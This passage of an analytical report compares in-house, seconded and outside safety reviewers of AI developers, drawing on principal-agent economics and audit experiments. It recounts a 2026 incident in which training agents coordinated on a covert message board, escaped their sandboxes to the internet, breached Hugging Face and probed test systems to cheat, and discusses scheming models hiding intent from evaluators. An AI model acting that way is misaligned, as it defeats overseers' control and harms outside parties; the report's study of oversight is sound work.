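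The investigators also corrected misreadings by spending more time on site. PHASEONE appeared throughout the messages, and they first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published account might have misdescribed how the agents coordinated.

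The agreement excluded larger questions about how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. They found no sign that agents had successfully deleted or rewritten records, but could not rule it out, because agents broke further into OpenAI's systems after the period under study. METR had estimated that a full investigation, including an attempt to trace the behavior to particular training runs, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

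Mother Jones fairly called the result "not exactly a complete study", though the investigators had already said much the same. They also thought they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI help. Their counts of agents and messages deserve more confidence than their account of the agents' motives, because a person can check a message count more easily than detect a summary that is slightly too favorable.

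Longer visits give reviewers more chance to learn how a system works. METR reports that the outsiders who found weaknesses in internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI had three weeks at each company.

### What familiarity hides

The longest-serving insider is not necessarily the best reviewer, because people stop noticing what they see every day. One of the laser laboratories Collins studied regarded the transformer in its working laser as insignificant, until a visitor from the Canadian laboratory saw that the laser's success depended on it. The laboratory that told others to make their electrodes to strict tolerances had apparently never had a reason to try a banister rail instead.

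Outsiders can also compare companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, while an employee of one developer seldom sees how another runs its tests. Comparing companies can help a reviewer decide where to look. For example, Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. A reviewer who had seen one elsewhere would know to search for it, even if the staff thought their agents were isolated.

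Reviewers from a rival organization are willing to criticize and know enough to do so, but they can still be wrong. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told Washington Monthly that when he wants to hear what is wrong with a project at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, he does best to ask people at its rival, Los Alamos. But at the end of the Cold War, according to the magazine, Livermore scientists reviewed the W88, a warhead designed at Los Alamos, and wrongly concluded that it was unsafe.

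The visitor who noticed the transformer had years of experience with lasers, and the Livermore reviewers designed warheads for a living. An outsider without such experience would probably have missed the transformer. The sociologist John Downer has described a similar dependence on specialist knowledge among aviation regulators. For AI, this favors reviewers who have trained and tested large models themselves, preferably at more than one organization. They should put their findings to the developer's engineers before publishing, and ask for evidence if the engineers offer an innocent explanation.

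## When must a review happen to change the outcome?

Even an experienced reviewer with good access can arrive too late. By the time a company is ready to release a model, it has paid for the training, and its engineers may have used the model for weeks. An earlier reviewer can usually change more but has less evidence to go on, and one who comes before training has no model to test.

### Five moments compared

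| Moment | Evidence available | What can still change | What waiting costs | Who can realistically review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, forecasts, security, results from earlier models | Almost everything, including whether to train the model | Idle computers and staff | In-house and seconded reviewers; outside reviewers can check security and public commitments |
| During training | Checkpoints, training data, the model's written reasoning, logs | Data, rewards and safeguards; the company can also go back to an earlier checkpoint | Little if review runs alongside training, but a pause holds up research | In-house and seconded reviewers; outside reviewers can supply tests for the company to run |
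| Before internal deployment | A nearly finished model with little record of real use | Who may use the model, with which tools and under what monitoring | Engineers wait for a better tool | In-house reviewers, and seconded reviewers already on site |
| Before release | The finished product and records of internal use | Filters, choice of customers, release date | Each day of testing can delay sales by a day | Outside reviewers as well as all the others |
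| Periodically, across the company | Several models, plus monitoring, security and working habits | Rules and systems that affect later models | Staff time, but no release has to wait | Seconded reviewers, or outside teams with broad access |

Changes are easiest to make before training. If a company's security is too weak to protect a much more capable model, the company can fix it before there is a model to steal. But the reviewer has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and that forecast may be wrong.

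Outsiders would find it hard to review a model just before internal deployment. Anthropic gave its own staff 24 hours to examine Mythos Preview at that point. An outside team that needed a week to get accounts and learn the tools could not have taken part, but a seconded reviewer who already knew the systems could have.

A company-wide review can find faults that don't belong to any one model, such as a monitoring system that skips some kinds of work. METR's periodic study of unreleased models is one such review, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes it as an attempt to measure the danger while the models are still secret. But a fault that appears the day after a six-monthly review could last almost six months before the next one, so a company also needs reviews that follow each model.

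### Why release may be too late

The best-known argument against relying on release tests is METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025. Testing just before sale makes sense for cars and children's toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before the company releases it. Thieves could take the weights, an employee could secretly misuse the model, or the model itself could sabotage research or copy its weights to computers outside the company. A test done after months of internal use can't prevent harm during those months.

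METR adds that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can end the risks of customers or staff using a model by withdrawing it, but a thief can still steal the weights until the company deletes them. METR therefore wants developers to forecast what their models will be able to do and to avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, it wants tests for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

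Another reason to start early is that the best evidence of some dangers may disappear before training ends, according to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming. It argues that tests of a finished model will miss a schemer only if two conditions hold. The model must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing alarming while its developers can catch it, and its reasoning must be too obscure for reviewers to work out how it would act in other circumstances.

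Both conditions might hold at the end of training but not in the middle. A half-trained model might write that it is playing along with its training to protect some other goal. Further training could teach it to stop writing this without removing the goal.

A training-run assessment would look for such evidence in the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. One of the three kinds Apollo describes is a checkpoint evaluation, in which the reviewer tests several checkpoints from the run. The company can run the reviewer's tests itself and return the results, and Apollo thinks companies should try this right away. Giving the reviewer direct access to the checkpoints is better because the reviewer can follow up on a strange answer.

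In a data inspection, the reviewer examines the model's training data, including its attempts at tasks and the reward each one received. This can show whether training rewarded scheming, which a separate test can't establish.

For a process review, the developer keeps a log of what went wrong during training and what it did in response. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning and add examples of nicer reasoning to the training data. One repair like this may be sensible, but twenty may teach the model to write reassuring things. A reviewer who sees only the finished model can't tell how many repairs there were.

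Secrecy is the main obstacle to data inspections. A company can keep large datasets on its own computers and limit how much leaves them, but a valuable training method may be short enough for a reviewer to remember after reading it once. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data between two neighboring checkpoints that behave differently. Seconded reviewers are better placed to inspect data than outside reviewers, who could more easily start with checkpoint evaluations.

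Apollo expects these assessments not to delay releases, since they can run alongside training. The review itself may cause no delay, but a serious finding could still force the company to pause or repeat part of the training run.

The argument about scheming is less secure than METR's, which holds even if no model ever schemes, because a model that doesn't scheme can still be stolen. Apollo says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge outside experiments, so it is unclear how to test for one. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments, which gives it an interest in making them standard.

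### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

When METR published its argument, the danger from models still under development was largely a prediction. The attack on Hugging Face is a real case, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept most of them apart. But all the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, which supplied software packages. On May 12 an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent used Artifactory to reach the internet.

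An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the board or understand its importance. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Security staff closed one known route to greater privileges and rebuilt the service, accidentally wiping the message board. OpenAI then restarted its tests of the models' hacking skills.

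By July 8 the agents had a new message board and another way onto the internet. On July 10 one of them found Hugging Face passwords and keys exposed online, and on July 11 agents ran commands on Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on July 19, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, and the company connected the two events the next day.

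A release review would not have prevented this attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove it. A review before employees began using the model might also have come too late. The agents attacked during an evaluation that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards to find out how dangerous its models were. Safety tests can be dangerous, so someone needs to review the arrangements before a capable model gets tools, even if the developer only plans to test it.

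Before training, a reviewer could have asked whether supposedly isolated agents shared any service connected to the internet, but probably wouldn't have found the unknown software flaws that the agents later used. A question about monitoring would have been easy to ask and very useful, because OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning on many training runs but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate itself after studying the attack, so it may be optimistic.

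A review during training had the best chance of changing the outcome. Sixty days passed between the first note and the first commands on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI later found that severe cases of unauthorized communication and attempts to cheat by probing the test systems had become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had also reinforced the probing. A reviewer who compared checkpoints or read samples of the agents' work might have noticed the increase, though OpenAI found it by looking back with the attack in mind. The outside investigators can't confirm this account of training because OpenAI limited the period they studied to July 7–13.

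But earlier evidence would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the attack, and the tests continued. The company has since promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. An early reviewer also needs a way to reach someone with the power to act.

The restart in July was another chance for review. The tests had already stopped, so waiting a few more days would have caused little disruption, and the traces of the agents' activity were recent. A reviewer could have insisted that OpenAI explain how the agents had reached the internet before giving them the same kind of task again. A rule requiring review after a serious incident would cover this case better than a fixed timetable.

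Some decisions happen too fast for any human to review. Wijk and colleagues found that AI agents developed a method of cheating on an entire hacking test within four hours. Software has to detect and stop behavior that spreads this quickly. The human reviewer's job is to check beforehand that the software covers the right activities and that somebody responds to its alarms.

### What a release review can still do

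The strongest argument for release review is that the finished product may behave very differently from the model in training. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise the systems around it, and found that this tendency could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. A reviewer who had tested only a checkpoint could greatly overestimate the danger to customers. The reviewer could also underestimate it if the company added a tool or changed a safeguard after the review. Early approval can't cover changes proposed later, as regulators learned from Boeing's late changes to the 737 MAX.

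Release also gives the most people access to a model. A model that was safe with a few hundred employees may not be safe with millions of customers, some of whom want help with crimes. METR accepts that testing at this stage can prevent many such harms and is probably necessary. The company can still, for example, sell the model only to selected customers or not sell it at all. In 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

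Internal use can improve the release review. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. Limited use by staff revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. If reviewers had required complete evidence before anyone used the model, they could never have obtained it. It seems better to let a small group use a model under close monitoring, and then review it again before wider use.

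Release reviewers often get too little time for any of this. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says these testers could use versions from different stages of training over several months. By contrast, reviewers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and SecureBio had four business days with Astra in 2026.

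These figures don't prove that testing windows have shrunk everywhere, since a large group of individual testers did different work from a specialist organization. But the GPT-4o arrangement shows that a developer can give outsiders early versions of a model long before release, so a late start is the company's choice. Four days of testing is a poor basis for the main outside check on a model.

### A worked example

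Suppose a company uses a model internally for ten weeks before release, and an outside organization tests it during the last three. Employees will have used the model for seven weeks before any outsider looks at it. If the testers report at the end, the company gets their findings after all ten weeks of internal use.

Now suppose internal use follows a 12-week training run, and the outside organization tests checkpoints from the end of weeks 4 and 8. Each test again takes three weeks, so the findings arrive at the end of weeks 7 and 11. Outside testing now starts before any internal use, and the company has a week to respond to the second set of findings before employees get the model. The testers work six weeks instead of three, but the release doesn't have to wait for them.

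The reviewers still haven't seen the model that employees will use. When internal use begins, the last checkpoint they tested is four weeks old, and a third of the training has happened since. If they start a three-week test of the finished model on the first day of internal use, the company gets the results after three weeks of use instead of ten. The company could also withhold the model until the test ends, so that employees don't use it before the results arrive, but this would delay internal work by three weeks.

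Weeks are a crude measure of exposure, because a thousand agents can do more damage in a day than ten engineers in a month. In July 2026, the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's computers only three days after their new message board appeared. At that speed, seven weeks without outside review is a long time, and even the three-week test could finish too late. The company would need working monitors and tight limits on access from the first day.

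### The gates companies now set

Before the attack, companies had rules for early testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company policies typically called for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an early OpenAI rule that required tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing. Under that rule, almost half of a model's effective compute could come after its last test. A short period of reinforcement learning could also change a model's behavior without coming close to doubling its effective compute.

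A later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for a model that reached the "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company planned to release it. The rules for internal models below that level were looser. In May 2026, the month agents left their first note in Artifactory, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its main risk process to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

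OpenAI tightened its rules after the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. It expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false.

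Despite the new controls, a model in training used a fault in the network settings to get limited internet access on September 20, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Eight days after that escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat safety cases as arguments about deployment. In a safety case for training, the company must instead argue that it can safely continue to change a model whose next version doesn't exist yet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using safety cases to justify development as well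 as deployment.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines ask developers to check training data with both AI agents and people, and to penalize models that exploit faults in their tests. Developers should also track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set limits at which the training run must stop. They should hide the model's written reasoning from its automated graders, because the model could otherwise learn to write whatever the graders reward. Apollo's process reviews would look for this problem.

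Under other guidelines, which deal with containment, developers should use checkpoints to attack their own sandboxes, and should store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. An alarm should be able to pause a run automatically before it causes harm. These measures address known failures in the July attack, but a future model may fail in some other way. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, leaving internal and external deployment to other rules.

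By November OpenAI had divided a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access. IT之家 reports that it has also built a control that can stop a research model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order.

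Outside organizations have started to look at training too. METR's two assessments at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire researchers will analyze models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that give Apollo training checkpoints, relevant data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. This arrangement is close to the assessment Apollo proposed in July, and it should help show whether checkpoints reveal anything that is hidden in the finished model.

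The pauses of 2026 show that a developer can stop expensive training when it is worried enough. These pauses followed escapes by OpenAI's own agents and, in August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would stop a run because a reviewer found its safety case weak, before anything had gone wrong.

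## Why do in-house reviewers come to side with the developer, and when are they still the better choice?

An in-house reviewer is often the first person who could call a safety case weak, but she is also the one the developer can most easily punish for saying so. Even if nobody threatens her, after some years at the company she may come to see its risks the way her colleagues do. A reviewer is captured when she comes to serve the interests of the people she reviews. This doesn't require a bribe, and a captured reviewer may believe she is doing her job well.

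### Four routes to capture

In-house reviewers can come to side with the developer because it controls their pay and promotion, because they share their colleagues' beliefs and become friends with them, because they depend on those colleagues for information, or because managers overrule them until they stop objecting. Having an outside employer would remove most of the pressure from pay but would do less about the other causes.

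The developer sets an in-house reviewer's salary and decides whether to promote her. She may also own shares in the company, which could lose value if she delays a release. If an outside organization employs her, the developer no longer controls her salary or promotion, but she might still hope to work for the developer later. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, mentions defense contractors who gave jobs to the civil servants they had dealt with. The contractor could say it had hired them for their talent, so nobody could prove the job was a reward. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. An outside organization that depends on the developer's fees also has a financial reason to side with the developer.

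Friendship and shared beliefs are harder to regulate. People who join an AI company usually think its work is worthwhile, and a reviewer who agrees with them may accept risks that an outsider would question. She also knows the people whose months of work her report could waste. The sociologist Michel Crozier, whose studies of French state organizations Tirole cites, found that foremen usually sided with their workers when dealing with superiors, and had a calmer workshop in return. Crozier thought that common sense, or even the general interest, often led supervisors to falsify the information they passed on, and a supervisor with such good reasons won't feel corrupt. Working outside the company weakens friendships with its staff, but AI safety is a small field, and an outside reviewer may still have the same friends and beliefs as they do. A seconded reviewer works beside the staff every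 day and may come to side with them, a danger that banks and nuclear plants have also had to deal with in their resident examiners.

A reviewer also needs colleagues to tell her which logs matter and why a test failed. If she embarrasses a team, its members may answer her later questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, as competing laser laboratories did with their visitors. She may therefore soften one finding so that the team keeps telling her about other problems. Moving her outside the organization makes this worse, because she then needs the developer's cooperation for almost everything.

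Finally, a reviewer who has repeatedly objected and lost may stop objecting. She may decide that her standards are unreasonable, or keep saving her credibility for a more serious case. She also has less reason to investigate. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) discusses earlier experiments in which workers had to make an effort to learn the facts. They had less incentive to do so if the manager kept the right to decide or monitored them closely. Moving the reviewer outside the company doesn't solve this, because the developer can ignore an outside reviewer too. A right to publish gives her some reason to keep going, because other people may act on what she finds. The power to stop a release addresses the problem more directly, though Boeing's delegated reviewers had legal authority and still came under pressure.

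### What a supervisor's silence is worth

Tirole's working paper, which he developed into a well-known 1986 article, explains how a supervisor can become useless even when everyone behaves sensibly. In the three-level organization he describes, an agent does the work, a principal wants it done well, and a supervisor sees more of the work than the principal can.

In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample for faults. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived. Tirole assumes that the worker dislikes effort, that the engineer cares only about income, and that both dislike risk. He also assumes that the engineer checks diligently, so the only question is whether the engineer will report the faults.

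If the principal can see every payment, she can solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, whatever the report says. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the principal can use the report to decide what to pay the worker.

Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A report of many faults would cut the worker's pay, so both do better if the engineer reports few faults and they share the money. The principal has no other evidence of quality, so she learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire the engineer.

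Tirole acknowledges that this is an extreme case. If the principal later learns about quality from another source, she can tie the supervisor's pay to what she learns. An AI company could make part of a reviewer's pay depend on whether serious incidents follow a release. But a bad decision might cause no incident for years, and no reviewer could repay the cost of a catastrophe.

The secret reward is rarely money, because money leaves evidence. Workers can reward a foreman by not striking, or by blaming someone higher up when things go wrong. Such bargains are usually unspoken and become easier to keep the longer two people work together. Because the agent knows what really happened, the agent can tell whether the supervisor has kept the bargain much more easily than the principal can check the supervisor's loyalty.

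Tirole concludes that organizations may want to rotate supervisors and hire consultants, who have little time to build up favors. He notes that consultants are expensive and often see less of the organization. AI companies face a similar trade-off with outside reviewers. He also expects organizations to rely on impersonal rules, because a supervisor with no discretion has little to trade. A rule that forbids release above a fixed test score would limit discretion in this way, but somebody would still have to choose the test and decide whether the score reflected the model's full capability. Tirole doesn't think independent bodies fully solve the problem either, since countries that set up a special force to police the police still have to decide who will oversee it.

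How well this applies to AI depends on who the principal is. If the principal is the chief executive and the agent is a product team, the chief executive can pay the reviewers a fixed wage and keep them out of that team. If the principal is the public, the agent is the whole company, including the chief executive, and it openly pays the reviewers' salaries. The public can't pay them a fixed wage itself. A chief executive may therefore have good reason to trust in-house reports that the public has much less reason to trust.

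In the 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. This assumption fits safety review, since leaving out a failed test is easier than fabricating a convincing one. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add a bargain before the review in which the agent rewards the supervisor for not looking. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Some AI tests are cheap, but others take weeks of skilled work, and a reviewer who skips one of those leaves no false report for anyone to find.

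### Sending in an outside auditor at random

Kofman and Lawarree (1993) model shareholders who employ a manager with private information in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*. The shareholders can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. Both kinds make mistakes. Kofman and Lawarree find that the best contract may combine the two by sending in external auditors at random.

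They also find that harsher punishment can make collusion more expensive to prevent. Suppose a manager would lose $100,000 if the internal auditor reported the truth. He would pay up to $100,000 for silence, so the shareholders have to offer the auditor at least that much for an honest report. Doubling the manager's penalty would double the minimum reward they have to offer.

Suppose the shareholders now send an external auditor in one case out of five, and this auditor always finds the truth. An internal auditor caught hiding something loses $50,000, so she expects to lose $10,000 on average by staying silent. The manager gains only $80,000 on average from her silence, because one time in five he pays the penalty anyway. A reward of $70,000 is now enough to keep her honest, which is $30,000 less than before, and the saving can help pay for the external audits. The figures are only illustrative,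 but they show how a few unpredictable outside reviews can improve the in-house reviews that nobody rechecks.

For AI, this means large fines for hiding a danger would also give a developer more reason to keep its own reviewers quiet. A government that introduced such fines would need to protect those reviewers or check their work. The outside check should also be hard to predict. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers now have a good deal of influence over when outside assessments happen, so a company can prepare for them.

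The weak point is the assumption that external auditors never collude. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) describes a principal who has no such auditor and instead sets two supervisors to check each other. Each has a reason to report if the other might, like two suspects whom the police question separately. Two in-house teams could do this for a chief executive who wants the truth, but they would be a poor check on one who doesn't, because both teams would have the same boss.

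Shareholders also may not know which auditors are honest, so if they offer a reward large enough to stop dishonest auditors from taking bribes, they have to pay it to honest ones too. Without the reward, dishonest auditors take bribes and audits become a weaker deterrent. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) treats this as a tradeoff in which allowing some bribery can be optimal. A shareholder might reasonably tolerate a few bribes, but this is harder to justify in AI safety, where one hidden result could matter more than all the honest ones.

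Khalil and Lawarree (2006) drop the assumption that the principal can commit in advance to an audit. They find that an auditor who is easy to compromise can then be "totally useless", and that even very stiff sanctions for fraud don't help. Without that commitment, independent external auditors become more valuable. An AI company that can cancel its own reviews when a deadline approaches is in a similar position.

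### Asking a biased expert, or letting her decide

These models are about a supervisor who hides what she knows. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asks who should make a decision when an agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. The principal can ask the agent for advice and decide herself, or let the agent decide.

Dessein finds that the principal should usually let the agent decide, unless their interests differ a lot relative to her uncertainty. If she instead asks for advice and corrects for the agent's bias, the agent will expect the correction and exaggerate. She will then correct for the exaggeration too, until the agent can credibly convey only something vague. She loses more from vague advice than from a slightly biased decision. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless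 the conflict of interest is extreme.

At many AI companies, leaders make the final decision after reviewers give a recommendation. Dessein's result gives leaders who broadly agree with their reviewers a reason to delegate more decisions to them. The public has another reason to want this, because leaders may be keener to release than the reviewers they overrule.

The result depends on the principal knowing how biased the agent is. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that it can fail if only the agent knows when the two sides' interests conflict. They tested such a case in a laboratory, where a manager and a worker faced a choice of three projects. In three of four possible situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the worker's favorite paid the worker 120 points and the manager 10, while the manager's favorite paid the reverse. Only the worker knew which situation they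 were in. The manager could ask the worker for a message and then choose, or let the worker choose from all or some of the projects.

Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it when they didn't. In theory, a manager who delegates should give the worker a free choice only if their interests conflict less than 30% of the time. Managers imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely, but they often preferred to keep the decision and ask the worker for advice, whether or not conflict was likely.

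In-house reviewers' past reports can be a poor guide to their honesty when the company has a lot at stake. A reviewer may report honestly on 50 models that the company was willing to fix or delay, then understate the problems with one that it badly needs to sell.

### A comparison with assumed numbers

Suppose a company has to decide how freely to release a model. The right answer is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0, meaning very tight restrictions, to 1, meaning light ones. The company can also choose a value above 1, meaning even lighter restrictions. The loss from a wrong decision is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, and an error of 0.4 gives a loss four times as large. These numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the trade-off.

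An insider knows the right answer but leans toward release by an amount *b*. If she decides, the loss is always *b*², which is 0.04 when *b* = 0.2.

An outsider has no lean but has to estimate the right answer. With no information, she would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12 on average, or about 0.083, which is the variance of the right answer. If access removes a share *r* of that variance, she loses (1 − *r*)/12. She does better than the insider if her typical mistake is smaller than the insider's lean *b*, which requires *r* to be greater than 1 − 12*b*², or 0.52 when *b* is 0.2.

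An insider with only a small bias is hard to outperform. At *b* = 0.1, the outsider needs an *r* above 0.88. Once *b* passes about 0.29, even a decision-maker with no information does better than the insider.

A seconded reviewer might know slightly less than an employee and lean slightly toward the developer. With *r* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05, the remaining uncertainty adds 0.0083 to the loss and the lean adds 0.0025, for a total of about 0.011. Dessein likewise finds that the principal sometimes does best by handing control to an intermediary.

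| Who decides | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Someone with no information | 0.083 |
| Someone with no information of their own, advised by the insider (*b* = 0.2) | 0.061 |
| Outsider with *r* = 0.3 | 0.058 |
| Insider with *b* = 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Insider with *b* = 0.2, under a rule that allows nothing above 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Outsider with *r* = 0.7 | 0.025 |
| Seconded reviewer with *r* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05 | 0.011 |

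The figure for advice illustrates Dessein's argument. With a lean of 0.2, the insider can credibly send only two messages, "very tight" when the right answer is below 0.1 and "not very tight" when it is above. The decision-maker chooses 0.05 after the first message and 0.55 after the second. If the right answer is exactly 0.1, the insider wants 0.3, which is equally far from those two choices. If it is any higher, she prefers the more relaxed message. The decision-maker therefore hears the "very tight" warning in only a tenth of cases.

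Capping the insider's choice at 0.8 cuts her loss by more than a quarter, because it stops her from going beyond 0.8 when the right answer is above 0.6. The cap sometimes forces her to be too strict, but it prevents more loss than it causes. With the cap in place, an outsider needs an *r* of about 0.65 to do better.

### Where the comparison fails

Nobody knows the size of the reviewer's lean, *b*. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average lean is still 0.2, but the average loss rises from 0.04 to 0.05, because the loss grows with the square of the lean. The lean can also grow as the reviewer makes friends or gets used to losing arguments. The seconded reviewer in the table does better than an outsider with *r* = 0.7 until her lean reaches about 0.13. After that, her better access no longer makes up for her lean, so a long secondment needs a set date for someone else to take over.

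The two kinds of error also do unequal harm. A delay of a few weeks costs money, while a release that helps someone make a biological weapon can't be reversed. If errors toward release are ten times as harmful as errors toward caution, the insider's loss rises from 0.04 to 0.4, because she always errs toward release. The outsider errs in both directions equally often, so her loss rises only by a factor of 5.5. The outsider now needs an *r* of just 0.13 to do better than the insider, and even less if she leans toward caution to allow for the unequal harm. For decisions that could lead to a catastrophe, this is a strong reason to accept a less informed reviewer.

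The insider may not know the right answer either. Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to reconcile the evidence on the pace of the company's progress. If the insider's knowledge removes only 90% of the variance, her loss rises to 0.048 and the *r* the outsider needs falls from 0.52 to 0.42.

The most serious failure is that the developer controls *r*. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can influence the scope and timing of outside assessments. A company that gives outsiders four days and an API can then correctly argue that its own staff understand the model better. The comparison would favor the in-house reviewer only because the company had kept *r* low. When outsiders have poor access, there is good reason to ask for better access before concluding that the review should stay inside.

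The developer can also choose which facts the outsider sees. The formula treats missing information as random noise, but if the developer shares the reassuring records first, the outsider's estimate will lean toward release too, even without any capture.

### When to keep the review in-house

In-house reviewers are the better choice when a decision can't wait for an outsider to learn the systems, as with Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview. They are also better placed to review the many small decisions made during training, such as whether to restart a run after an odd result, because a company couldn't send each one out for review.

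In-house reviewers are also a good choice when the company would suffer most of the harm itself. A developer doesn't want thieves to take its weights, or its agents to delete its research. A reviewer has little reason to play down these risks, although a team in a hurry may still cut corners. The company's interests diverge more from the public's when a delay would cost it sales and the harm would fall on other people, as with a model that could help with a cyberattack. An employee who is a reliable judge of the company's security might therefore still be a poor judge of when to release a model.

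In-house review is less suited to assuring the public, because companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries, as Brundage and colleagues note. An accurate in-house finding may be enough to get a fault repaired but not enough to persuade an insurer or a government.

A company could keep its own reviewers for daily work and let outsiders recheck a random sample of their decisions. To catch a reviewer who avoided looking for problems, the outsiders would need to see the tests she considered but didn't run, as well as those in her report. They would also need a record of the objections that managers overruled. If that record gets shorter every year, the models may be getting safer or the reviewers may have given up objecting, and someone from outside should talk to the reviewers to find out which.

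## Are outside reviewers independent of the companies they review?

Outsiders are a useful check on in-house reviewers only if they are free to disagree with the company, and working for another organization doesn't guarantee that. If the company chooses the reviewers, pays them or controls their access, they have a reason to please it. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a field experiment on pollution auditors in India.

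### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory hires and pays the auditor. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

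Working with the state regulator, the researchers took 473 plants in two industrial regions and changed the system for a random half of them. The experiment lasted two years and combined four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
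- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, who reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. The colleges took their own readings and found that only 41% did. The auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

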